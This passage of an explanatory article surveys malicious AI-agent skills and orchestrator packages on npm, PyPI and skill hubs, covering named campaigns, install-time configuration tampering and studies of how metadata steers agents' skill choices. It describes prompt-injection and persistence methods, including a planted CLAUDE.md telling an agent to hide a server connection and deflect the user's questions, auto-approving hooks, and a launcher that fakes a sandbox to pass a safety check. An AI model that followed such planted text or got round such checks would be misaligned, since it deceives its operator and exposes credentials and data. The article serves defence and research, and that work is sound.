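# Malicious agent skills and orchestrators on npm, PyPI and skill hubs

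## Skills, orchestrators, subagents and the registries that distribute them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a file system or an email account. Its *operator*, the person or organisation that runs it, can extend it with packages that strangers publish. Some of these are *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms. Others are *orchestrators*, which start further agents, write their instructions and collect their results. Operators get both from *registries*, public services that let anyone install a package by name. The best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Registries that carry only skills, such as ClawHub and skills.sh, are called *skill hubs*.

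A malicious skill or orchestrator is one whose publisher means to harm the people who install it, typically by stealing passwords, keys or files. Package registries have long carried malware, but a malicious agent package does not have to contain harmful code. A sentence of plain English can be enough, because the agent that reads it can already act on it.

### An agent inside its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through a program called a *harness*, such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw. The harness sends the model the operator's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs it and sends back the output, which the model uses to choose its next call. This repeats until the model judges the task complete. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests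 might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

A model works from its *context window*, the text it can see at a given moment. In Claude Code this holds the conversation, file contents, command output, loaded skills and system instructions. The operator trusts some of these sources much more than others, but the model receives them all as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than, say, a sentence on a web page, but no hard barrier enforces that priority. *Prompt injection*, text that gets an agent to follow instructions its operator did not give, exploits this weakness. A malicious skill can do so more easily because its text is supposed to be instructions.

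According to Anthropic, Claude Code can access the project's files and, through the terminal, "any command you could run". Permissions limit this access. In manual mode, the harness asks the user for approval with a *permission prompt* before each file edit or shell command. In auto mode, the default in the terminal for current versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, so the user sees few prompts.

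### What a skill contains, and when the agent reads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published standard for the format, requires a single file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of metadata that must include a name and a description, of up to 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in Markdown, with no restrictions on form. The skill's folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

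An agent reads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the harness loads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model decides that a skill fits the task, it loads the whole of SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates these stages with a PDF skill. The model reads SKILL.md, then a separate file on filling in forms. It can also run a bundled Python script that extracts the form fields, without loading the script's code into the context window.

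This saves space, but it also gives a publisher several openings. The description is present in every session, even if nobody uses the skill, so its author can influence when the model chooses the skill. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, once Claude Code loads the body of a skill, it stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, so an instruction written for one task remains in view during the next. Bundled scripts can run without the model or the operator having read them. Claude Code also extends the standard with shell commands embedded in the skill text. The harness runs these commands and replaces them with their output before the model sees anything, so the model cannot refuse them, though administrators can turn the feature off.

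The `allowed-tools` metadata field lets a skill's author list tools that the agent may use without asking while the skill is active. Despite its name, it doesn't limit the agent to those tools, and all others stay available under the operator's usual settings. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,309 listings from two skill marketplaces. Of the 6,061 whose metadata could be parsed, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than the folder's contents could do. Developers tended to ask for too much in older permission systems such as Android's, but skill authors lose nothing by declaring too little because the field restricts nothing.

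### Subagents and the two forms of orchestrator

A *subagent* is an agent that another agent or a program starts to do part of a task. It works in its own context window and, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains, returns only a summary, which keeps long logs and search results out of the main conversation. The main agent therefore learns little about what the subagent did beyond what the summary reports.

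The publisher of an installed orchestrator largely writes the instructions its subagents receive. An orchestrator can consist entirely of text, as a skill or prompt that makes the operator's main agent delegate. Such a skill might direct the agent to start one subagent to gather material and another to check it, and specify what to tell each one. Claude Code ships with skills that orchestrate work this way. A line of metadata can also make Claude Code run a skill in a subagent, and the publisher's text then becomes that subagent's prompt. With a text-only orchestrator, the harness still mediates every agent's access to the machine, and a model may refuse to follow the text.

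The other form is a program, installed with npm or pip, that launches agents itself. It can do this through the harness's command line. Claude Code, for example, has a non-interactive mode for scripts and accepts whole subagent definitions at launch, each with a prompt, a list of tools and a permission mode. The program can instead embed the agent loop using a software development kit, which, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, gives it control over tools, permissions, cost limits and output. The publisher's code then determines what each agent reads, which tools it may use and whether a person is asked for approval. The program itself runs outside the harness under the operator's user account, so its direct actions trigger no permission prompts from the harness and don't depend on a model following instructions. A package can also combine the two forms by installing skills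 and launching agents.

### How operators install them

Installing an npm package used to mean running its publisher's code. npm's documentation lists preinstall, install and postinstall among the scripts that run during an installation, including a global one, and indirect dependencies could run theirs too. GitHub, which owns npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Version 12 of npm, released on 8 July 2026 (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, 2026), runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). pnpm, a rival package manager, had made the same change in January 2025, a date that Robert took from the npm registry's timestamps. The change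 does little to stop a malicious orchestrator program, because the operator installs it in order to run it.

Claude Code users can also install skills and subagents through plugins. A plugin bundles them with *hooks*, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, and *MCP servers*, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Discover plugins* describes an official catalogue that the company curates and a community catalogue with automated screening. Anyone can also set up their own marketplace. Anthropic warns that plugins can run arbitrary code with the user's privileges.

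ClawHub, the hub for OpenClaw, scans skills after publication with the VirusTotal malware service and a model-assisted code analyser. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillProbe* that such a scan cannot show whether a skill's description matches what its code does, or what happens when an agent uses several skills together.

| Route | Who may publish | Who reviews | What runs at installation |
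|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Anyone with an account | Nobody before publication | Before version 12, install scripts, including those of dependencies; since then, dependencies' scripts only if the operator allows them |
| pip (from PyPI) | Anyone with an account | Nobody before publication | The package's build code if it comes as source; none of its code if it comes as a prebuilt "wheel" |
| Skills command (skills.sh) | Anyone with a public code repository | No mandatory review | Nothing from the skill; the command copies a folder |
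| Claude Code plugin marketplace | Anthropic's selection, screened submitters, or anyone, depending on the marketplace | Anthropic, an automated screen, or nobody but the marketplace's owner | The harness copies files; hooks and MCP servers become active once it loads the plugin |
| ClawHub | Anyone with an account | Automated scan after publication | Nothing from the skill; a copy |

A skill marked "nothing" in the last column can still do harm, because its instructions take effect when an agent loads them, perhaps days later and in the middle of other work.

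### Why a package needs no software flaw

Unlike a conventional break-in, a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a bug to gain access, because the agent already has access to the shell, files and credentials, and the publisher only has to steer it. Two computer security terms that long predate language models describe this situation. A program has *ambient authority* when it can use all of its user's permissions simply because it runs as that user, without having to show which permission a given action draws on. A program that someone else steers into misusing such authority is a *confused deputy*.

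The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to write debugging output to a file in that directory that happened to contain the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. Nothing had malfunctioned. The compiler was allowed to write there and the user was allowed to choose an output file, but the compiler had no way to distinguish writes made under its own authority from writes made under the user's.

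Gao, Liu and He (2026) apply the idea to skills in *RuntimeTickets*. For example, a skill might draft a report and mail it to the person named in the task. A malicious version does the same but also mails the workspace's credential file to that address. Both messages go to a permitted recipient through a permitted tool and differ only in their contents. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the harm is split between text and code. A skill for editing presentations ends with a compulsory backup step, and the backup script uploads the finished file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine and the script looks like any other upload tool, but together they send the operator's document to a stranger.

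Pandey and colleagues accordingly describe installing a skill as giving it standing to direct the agent, without adding any privilege the session lacked. They also tried to measure how much of the session's existing authority skills use. A model read each skill's folder and found evidence of shell execution in half of the listings, file reading in 35% and credential access in 13%. When the researchers ran the skills in a sandbox, they saw shell use in only about one in twelve, though a single session exercises few of the things a skill can do. These figures describe what skills can reach and are weak evidence of intent, since only 5.4% of the listings were judged suspicious or malicious.

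### Who attacks, who is harmed, and what each side trusts

In most of this research the attacker is the publisher, whereas program analysis usually assumes that the code's author is honest and the danger comes from its inputs. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three types of adversary: authors who publish a harmful skill from the start, attackers who take over an honest author's account or repository, and negligent developers who unintentionally leave vulnerabilities. The negligent developers are hardly adversaries in the ordinary sense, though the operator's loss may be the same.

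The immediate victim is the operator, who assumes the package does what its description says. The harness treats installation as approval, and the agent treats the skill's text as instructions for the job. Zhao and colleagues call the agent "semi-trusted", meaning that it isn't malicious but faithfully carries out what the skill contains. This is a worst-case assumption, since real models refuse some of the instructions they read.

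Liu and colleagues use the term *consent gap* for the difference between what people approve and what a skill does. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL showed that a skill advertised as a GIF maker could download and run the MedusaLocker ransomware. In Claude Code, the operator's permission settings still govern every tool that a skill has not pre-approved, so their claim that an approved skill can read and write files and open connections without further prompts is too broad. But a publisher can pre-approve a great deal, and a person who has clicked through many prompts may not read the next one.

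Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who can write any byte of the skill but cannot alter the task the operator sets, the host's checking code or what the host's monitors observe. This assumption is reasonable for a skill inside a well-built harness. It does not hold for an orchestrator program running directly on the operator's machine, because the program writes the task each agent receives and can change files that belong to the operator's account, including settings.

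### From package malware to skill hubs

Before skills existed, researchers had documented hundreds of malicious packages on npm and PyPI, and cases in which one compromised maintainer account reached thousands of packages. Attacks have continued, and Robert's list for npm includes the Shai-Hulud worm, the insertion of a remote-access trojan into the widely used axios library, and the 17 June 2026 compromise of 57 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building agents.

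Anthropic released the skill format on 16 October 2025 and made it an open standard on 18 December. Vendors including OpenAI, in Codex, and Google, in Gemini CLI, adopted it, so the same skill folder could work with several companies' agents. The hubs that distribute skills grew quickly. Liu and colleagues found 15,082 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in December 2025, and a crawl one month later found 73,193. Part of that increase may come from an undercount in December, because Liu and colleagues had to list the site's contents through its search function, which can miss entries. Pandey and colleagues report that by March 2026 a study of three platforms and GitHub had counted 238,180 unique skills. Attackers began using the hubs in the same months, most visibly in ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread password-stealing malware through ClawHub.

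More recent totals are larger and harder to compare. Zhao and colleagues cite at least 67,453 skill versions on ClawHub, more than 963,000 skills on skills.sh and over 2.27 million SKILL.md files on SkillsMP, and attribute the differences to how the skills were collected. SkillsMP gathers files from public repositories, which contain many copies. Liu and colleagues started with 42,447 skills and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, near-empty files, skills not in English and skills from repositories that were no longer available.

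## How a malicious package is made to look legitimate

Few people read a package's code before they install it. They judge it by its name, whether it does what it promises, who seems to have published it and how many others use it. Attackers have faked all of these. Much of this is easy, because publishers write their own package pages, and anyone with enough accounts can generate downloads and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like.

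### Names and publishers

Some malicious packages have names easily mistaken for another. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists skills on ClawHub with names such as "clawwhub" and "cllawhub", along with many near-identical skills from one account, some of them among the hub's most downloaded. Other packages have names that people are likely to search for. SafeDep's *Polymarket npm Packages Steal Crypto Wallet Keys* describes nine npm packages for people who trade on the betting site Polymarket, one of which, polymarket-claude-code, evidently targeted traders who use AI coding tools. Impersonators can also exploit a project's change of name. When OpenClaw's developer had to drop the original name, Clawdbot, in January 2026, impersonators took the old handles within hours, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack.

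Package pages also link to a source code repository, and this link can be misleading. All nine Polymarket packages linked to one GitHub repository with 69 stars, whose README (introductory page) falsely promised that the software encrypted wallet keys before they left the user's machine. A link can also point to a stranger's project. MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) reports that npm does not check the link, though many users take it as npm's confirmation of who made the package. That trojan, @chatgptclaude_club/claude-code, contained all of Anthropic's real program plus three files that sent the user's prompts, conversations and login data to the attacker. To its users it behaved just like Claude Code. Its publisher released 19 versions from August 2025, and it had been downloaded 435 times when npm removed it. Another package, agenthub-multiagent-mcp, also had a false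 repository link.

Attackers can exploit a developer's reputation by copying their GitHub project. In a campaign that Netskope tracked, attackers cloned well-known repositories of AI tools, then put a password stealer in a subfolder or changed the download links in the instructions. The front page still listed the original contributor, according to Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026). Panther reports that attackers in a campaign related to PromptMink, an npm operation aimed at cryptocurrency developers, put other people's names on their own commits (recorded changes to a repository). This is possible because Git, the version-control system GitHub uses, records whatever author name the committer enters.

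### TrojanPony: working copies of popular skills

In late November 2026 the security company AIR reported on TrojanPony, a campaign that spread Windows malware through copies of popular Claude Code skills and plugins. According to Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*, one GitHub account published altered versions of several of them between 26 July and 1 August, including agents-council, andrej-karpathy-skills and ponytail, which gets an agent to write as little code as possible. The ponytail copy was called ponytail-improved, which gave people a reason to choose it over the original.

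The copies still did the original job, but they also started a hidden program. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that the installation command for ponytail-improved launched the program, and that the plugin version did so with administrator rights in a hidden window. The agents-council copy launched it on every call to the tool. The program was a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, under a new name. It loaded a library file from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. That file installed MopsStealer, a trojan that restarts with Windows and downloads further modules, including one that steals credentials. Operators who installed one of the copies on Windows can look in `~/.claude/skills` and `~/.claude/plugins` for an .exe file next to gup.xml and libcurl.dll.

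Five of the fakes appeared among GitHub's trending projects with 2,482 stars between them, which AIR believes the attacker bought. One went from 175 to 567 stars in a week. A copy of ponytail was also listed on skills.sh with passes from three security scanners, and it was still there on 29 November, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026). Someone who tried the skill, looked at its stars and checked its scan results would have found nothing wrong.

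AIR counted 487 infected repositories on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks (copies under other GitHub accounts) of the fake skills. Another 51 belonged to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, which automated accounts had copied 50 times in seven minutes. The attacker had also used a developer's stolen access token to alter 20 genuine repositories, and the last three offered fake AI desktop applications. Infobae points out that the total is not a count of the computers the trojan reached. It is unclear how many of the forks came from deceived users and how many from accounts the attacker controlled. The account that published the fake skills has since disappeared, but the forks remain online, including 125 of ponytail-improved.

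### syncagents: a clone with one extra file

The Python package syncagents, which appeared on PyPI in June 2026, was a clone of the established package agentsync. OSV's *MAL-2026-6083* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, reports that the Python source was a word-for-word copy and that the README, change log and project links all pointed to the real package's page. The README also mentioned "syncagents" as a name used on npm, so a reader who tried that name on PyPI would have got the attacker's package.

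The only addition was a Windows library of about 2.9 megabytes, which the package loaded whenever a program imported agentsync, the name given in the cloned documentation. A comment in the code described the file as a faster parser, but nothing else in the package used it, and the loader suppressed any error that might have revealed it. The README advertised "Zero dependencies. Nothing to audit". Because the code ran on import, blocking code from running at installation would not have stopped it.

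The library stole browser data, SSH keys and the credentials of AI tools, recorded keystrokes and redirected cryptocurrency payments. It could also use any GitHub tokens it found to insert malicious code into the victim's automated builds, and that code might then spread to other people's software. OSV lists two malicious versions but no download figures, so the number of victims is unknown.

### Download counts on ClawHub

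A copy still has to get noticed, and on ClawHub the most visible sign of quality was the download count. In January 2026 O'Reilly tested how reliable that count was with a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. Its page looked harmless because ClawHub mainly displayed SKILL.md, as ClawSouls explains, while the agent also read a second file with a prompt telling it to run a command that contacted O'Reilly's server (Prompt Risk DB reproduces the steps). The command did no damage, and the skill showed users a message that he had harmlessly hacked them, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

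O'Reilly then inflated the count to more than 4,000 with a simple script. ClawHub didn't limit requests or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the test. MITRE (2026), which catalogues attacks on AI systems, mentions 4,000 downloads within an hour, but these were O'Reilly's own requests, not downloads by users.

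By March ClawHub had added limits on repeated downloads, but Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a way around them. A function that raised the download counter was open to the public by mistake and skipped every check. Silverfort's researchers used it to add more than 20,000 downloads to a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, which moved the skill to first place in its category. Over the next six days the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities and sent the researchers each user's name and network domain. One installation can run many times, so probably fewer than 3,900 people were affected. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report.

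Popularity figures remain unreliable even when one counter is fixed. Check Point found a campaign of fake trading and gambling tools with more than 44,000 downloads on the software site SourceForge, about 37,460 of them from Android devices, although the tools had no Android version. The attackers had also collected favourable votes and comments on VirusTotal (Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware*, 2026). In late November 2026, accounts promoting fake game cheats gave one another some 340,000 GitHub stars, or roughly 200 per repository (TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*). Genuine stars can also mislead. In a test, AIR placed a fake skill in a marketplace repository that already had about 36,000 stars (The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

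### When the agent chooses the package

Operators increasingly ask an agent to find a package, and the agent judges it by much the same signals a person would. Silverfort's researchers asked an OpenClaw agent for the best skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the researchers' own skill, explaining that it had the highest score. That score depended partly on the faked downloads.

The security company Island calls the deliberate use of this weakness "AgentBaiting". It had been studying FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. Public AI registries carried over 600 listings for them, some with the attacker's README copied onto the registry's page. When Island's researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, both recommended the same malicious repository as their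 first choice. Claude Code, asked for a skill for writing film-style prompts, recommended a legitimate one but also passed on the malicious one's instructions, which told the user to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs it inspected the repository more closely and refused to recommend it. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes these examples, which do not show how often the assistants fail.

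Controlled experiments have measured success rates, though under artificial conditions. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) took 100 popular skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories, and changed only the text of SKILL.md. They studied two steps separately, the first being discovery, in which a registry searches its skills and ranks the results. Registries commonly rank skills by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and favour skills whose embeddings are close to the query's. The researchers added about 20 tokens to each skill, chosen by a search program to raise its score. The altered version scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. When ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time, compared with roughly 50% and 15% for a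 skill placed at random.

They then approximated ClawHub's ranking, which also considers popularity:

score = word match + embedding match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because the score uses the logarithm of downloads, the first 100 add more to it than the next 3,900, so even a modest number of fake downloads helps a new skill considerably. Altered versions with 579 downloads, the average for a ClawHub skill, beat the baseline in 74% of cases. In comparisons using newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% at launch but only 40% an hour later, when downloads had begun to count against them.

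In the second step, selection, the agent chooses among the results. Saha and colleagues gave an agent two versions of a skill that worked identically, but one had an extra sentence in its description. The extra sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. Four models made 2,000 choices each and picked the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the sentence had no effect. The models accepted claims they couldn't check, but this doesn't show that they preferred a dangerous skill to a safe one, since both versions did the same thing.

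A malicious skill competes with every other skill in the registry and has to be both retrieved and chosen. Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MetaCascade* with four collections totalling 102,368 skills. They rewrote the metadata of 1,540 skills, using a model's choices between competing descriptions to improve each one, and then ran 7,690 tasks that had not been used in the rewriting. For each task, the test system retrieved five skills and an agent chose one. An attack counted as a success only if the agent chose the rewritten skill.

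With GPT-5.4, this happened in 74% of tasks. Wen and colleagues also combined Saha and colleagues' two techniques, but that attack succeeded in only about 37% of tasks, so the earlier figures overstate how well those techniques work against a whole registry. Four defences, two that reorder search results and two that scan skills for danger, lowered the rate for the rewritten metadata to 63% on average, and the most effective lowered it to 55%. With four other recent models, the rate ranged from 60% to 86%, depending on the model, agent and collection. The study included no Anthropic or Google model. Its test registry ranked skills by text similarity, whereas an attacker on ClawHub would also have to compete with established skills' download counts or fake downloads.

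### PromptMink: documentation that appeals to coding agents

The attackers behind the PromptMink campaign may have been deliberately writing for AI agents. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) traces the campaign to September 2025 and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The group used two layers of packages. The outer layer, the bait, offered working functions for cryptocurrency software and contained no malicious code. Each bait package depended on a long list of other packages, most of them popular and genuine, but a few belonged to the attackers and stole credentials. When npm removed one of these on 7 October, the group published identical code under a new name the same day and updated the bait to use it, so the bait kept its history and reputation. Pezo's team found 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months.

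One of the bait packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk, was added to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent, on 28 February 2026. The commit listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The hidden dependency could collect secrets from the machine running the agent and give the attackers access to the user's wallet. A month earlier, an agent on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had described using the same package to create a cryptocurrency because the package had a function it needed.

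Pezo concludes that coding agents were probably the real targets, citing these two cases and READMEs that advertise how well each package works. Attackers can also test such documentation on a model before publishing it, which they cannot easily do with a human victim. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A co-author line shows that Claude helped write the commit, but not whether Claude found the package itself or the developer asked for it.

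### What verified publishers and provenance records would fix

A registry can verify a publisher by confirming who controls the account, for example through a company's web domain. It can also display *provenance records*, which are signed statements from a build service that name the repository and commit from which it built a package. npm and PyPI let publishers attach these records. For skill registries, Saha and colleagues recommend signed attestations, transparency logs and trust levels, and Wen and colleagues call for protection of metadata and evidence of a skill's origin.

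Provenance records would expose false repository links, but only to people who check them. The publisher of the fake Claude Code could not have obtained a record naming Anthropic's repository, and the publisher of syncagents could not have obtained one naming the agentsync project's. As long as many honest packages have no record, though, a missing one will not alarm anybody. Verified accounts would make it harder for a group like the one behind PromptMink to return under a new name on the day of a removal, though a state-linked group could probably find accounts that pass verification.

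A record of a package's origin does not show its publisher's intent. A record for ponytail-improved would have correctly shown that the package came from its publisher's own repository. PromptMink's bait packages could also have had accurate records, and finding the malicious code would have required checking every dependency. The 20 repositories altered with a stolen token belonged to a real developer, so verifying the owner's identity would have made them look safer. A record also covers only one version, and some clones became malicious only later.

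In the selection experiment, an unsupported claim of trustworthiness in the description was enough to shift the models' choices. So if an agent chooses what to install, the registry would have to supply the verified status separately from any text the publisher can edit, and the harness would have to check that status before installing, whatever the agent recommends.

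## What installing a package lets it change

A malicious package can run code when the operator installs it or when another program first loads it, even if no agent has read it. That code can do anything the operator's account can do. Ordinary package malware uses this opportunity to steal passwords and keys. On a machine with AI agents, the code can also edit the agents' configuration files, which affects every later session, including those unrelated to the package.

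### Code that runs before any agent

Malicious npm packages usually get in through an install script, which runs with the operator's rights. npm gives the script the path of the folder where the operator ran the command, so the script can write to the operator's project. It can also write to the home directory. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that a skill can also have the agent install a package, whose scripts then run automatically. The two packages examined most closely below date from May and June 2026, before npm 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default.

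A prebuilt Python package runs no code when pip installs it, but it can contain a startup file ending in `.pth`. Python reads these files every time it starts, mainly to find extra library folders, but it also executes any line that begins with `import`. The publisher's code then runs whenever the operator starts a Python program in that environment, even one that never uses the package. Attackers who compromised a release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, used such a file. Code in a Python or JavaScript package can instead run when a program imports the package, as it did in syncagents.

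### The files that configure an agent

Most of the known cases involve Claude Code, which keeps its configuration in plain text files. Files in the operator's home directory (`~`) apply to every project on the machine, and files in a project's folder apply to that project. A program running under the operator's account can normally edit both.

| File | What a planted entry gains | When it takes effect |
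|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md`, standing instructions in plain language | Influence over everything the agent does, as far as the model follows the text | At the start of every session |
| `settings.json`, list of permitted tools | Actions without a permission prompt | Usually at once, even in a running session |
| `settings.json`, hooks | Code that runs repeatedly with the operator's rights, whatever the model decides | Each time the chosen event occurs |
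| `~/.claude.json` or a project's `.mcp.json`, lists of MCP servers | Tools whose descriptions the model reads, and a copy of whatever the agent passes to them | In every session that loads the server |

Each of these entries lasts until somebody deletes it, and an entry in the home directory also applies to projects that the operator creates later.

A planted CLAUDE.md can shape what an agent attempts, but it cannot grant permissions, which the harness enforces separately. Claude Code shows an approval dialog when a project's CLAUDE.md imports text from outside the project. It skips the dialog for a CLAUDE.md in the home directory, which Anthropic describes as one of the "files you wrote yourself", though an install script can also write it. Claude Code combines the CLAUDE.md files, so the operator's own instructions keep working and nothing seems to be missing.

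Lists of permitted tools merge in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, so a planted permission is added to the operator's own rules without replacing any. Since version 2.1.257, a project's files cannot switch off permission prompts altogether, and the permissions in its shared settings take effect only after the operator accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. These restrictions protect against a hostile repository but give little protection against an install script, which can edit the settings in the home directory, where neither restriction applies. Settings that an organisation manages centrally are harder to get around, because they override the operator's files and a script without administrator rights usually cannot change them.

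Hooks run without the model deciding to call them. A SessionStart hook runs whenever a session begins or resumes. A PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call, receives its details, and can approve it without a prompt, although the operator's explicit rules against an action still apply. Hooks run with the user's permissions (Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*). They matter especially to orchestrator users, because hooks from settings files also run when subagents call tools (Anthropic's *Hooks reference*).

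In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before using a new MCP server from a project's `.mcp.json`. According to Anthropic's documentation, it loads the server without approval in non-interactive runs, SDK sessions and cloud sessions, because it cannot show the prompt there. Orchestrators launch agents through non-interactive runs or the SDK, so they are more exposed to a planted server than a person working at a terminal.

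### 0x2ai-demo4: a relay and instructions to hide it

OSV republishes records from the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) public database of malicious packages. The two records examined here are based on reports from Amazon Inspector, a security scanning service. OSV's *Malicious code in 0x2ai-demo4 (npm)* (2026) covers version 1.2.0 of a package whose install script copied files into the operator's project without prompting for permission.

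One file, `.mcp.json`, registered an MCP server that the author controlled. The server's tools let an agent post to a chat room, save memories, change settings and send queries to other companies' models. Whatever the agent passed to these tools went through the author's server, and every installation used the same access token.

The script also planted a CLAUDE.md file that gave the agent a persona, instructions to conceal the server connection and the token from the user, and wording for deflecting questions. If the model complied, a user who noticed something odd and asked the agent about it could have received a prepared answer.

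Two smaller additions were a slash command, which is a saved prompt that the user runs by typing its name, and a settings file with a status line command. Claude Code runs a status line command to fill a line at the bottom of the terminal, so it too runs without the user asking. OSV does not describe what the planted status line command did. Anthropic evidently considers status lines similar to hooks, since the setting that lets administrators block unapproved hooks also restricts status lines.

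The package also contained a launcher that started Claude Code with permission prompts switched off. Unlike the planted files, the launcher had an effect only if the operator ran it, but the agent could then change files and run commands without approval.

OSV concludes that conversations in any later session in the folder would pass silently through the author's server. Anthropic's documentation suggests a narrower risk, because a person who opened an interactive session would have had to approve the new server first, whereas a script that started agents in the same folder would have loaded it without asking for approval.

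The author's purpose is also unclear. A chat room, participants and several model providers suggest a product for agents working together, and "demo4" suggests a trial version. An honest product could have asked permission before connecting the operator's agent to an outside server. Companies do instruct their assistants not to discuss how they work, but a cover story goes well beyond that. OSV gives no download or victim counts and no examples of the author misusing data.

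### claude-all-config: the author's settings in four harnesses

The name claude-all-config promises a ready-made configuration, so people who installed it may well have expected it to change their settings. OSV's *MAL-2026-4522* (2026) lists three malicious versions. Their install script wrote to the home directory, where the changes applied to every project, and it covered Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and Kiro, another coding agent. It made five kinds of change:

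1. It registered an MCP server for the messaging service Telegram, with the author's own chat as the default destination. If an agent sent its operator a notification through this server, the author received it.
2. It copied the author's keys for four online services, including the model providers Z.AI and MiniMax, into the operator's configuration. Requests made with these keys ran on the author's accounts.
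3. It placed its own `gemini` and `codex` commands ahead of the real ones. These loaded the author's keys and then started the real program, so the operator saw the usual tool. The `gemini` version also added an option that approves the agent's actions automatically.
4. It permitted shell commands, file writes and web requests without prompts in the settings for Claude Code and Gemini. A launcher turned off Claude Code's prompts entirely, and it falsely marked the machine as a sandbox to get past a safety check for the administrator account.
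5. If the machine lacked uvx, a tool for running Python programs, it downloaded an installer from the tool's maker and ran it without fixing a version or checking the contents.

The loosened permissions are probably the most dangerous part, because they help other attackers as well. If an agent with these settings reads a web page that contains a prompt injection, the harness no longer requires the user's approval before the agent acts on it.

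OSV treats the package as silently sending users' data to its author. That is clearly right for the Telegram messages, but less certain for the prompts sent with the author's keys. Those prompts went to commercial services, and how much of them the account holder could read depends on each service. The author was also paying for strangers' requests and had published working keys that anyone could use. This looks at least as much like a developer packaging a personal setup, secrets included, as like an attempt at theft. OSV reports neither victims nor evidence of intent, and the standard category it applies to both packages covers code that "appears to be malicious".

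### A program in the .claude folder

Singh's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes five packages that are harder to explain as innocent. Two accounts, superbase and micresoft, published them within an hour. The packages imitated libraries mostly connected with Supabase and Microsoft, and came with convincing documentation or compiled code. Some had version numbers that matched the real packages' recent releases.

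Each package contained a `.claude` folder with `settings.json`, a file many projects have, and `settings`, a 4.5-megabyte Linux program that npm ran before the rest of the installation. In one package, a later step failed because it tried to download a file that did not exist. The program had already run by then, but an operator who saw the error might have assumed that nothing had happened.

The `settings.json` file also contained a SessionStart hook to run the program again. Singh's claim that this would happen every time the developer opened Claude Code in the project, for days or weeks, is probably too strong. npm puts each package in its own subfolder of the project, and Anthropic states that Claude Code reads project hooks only from the `.claude` folder of its working directory. The hook would therefore do nothing unless someone started a session inside the package's folder or copied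 the file to the project's own `.claude` folder. Singh mentions such copying as a possibility but does not show that the malware did it.

The evidence that the program steals credentials is also indirect. Singh inferred this from a server address in the compressed file and from references to the home directory, Git data and information about running processes. Microsoft's scanner flagged the program too. Singh reports no observed theft or victims.

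### SANDWORM_MODE: a worm that registers its own MCP server

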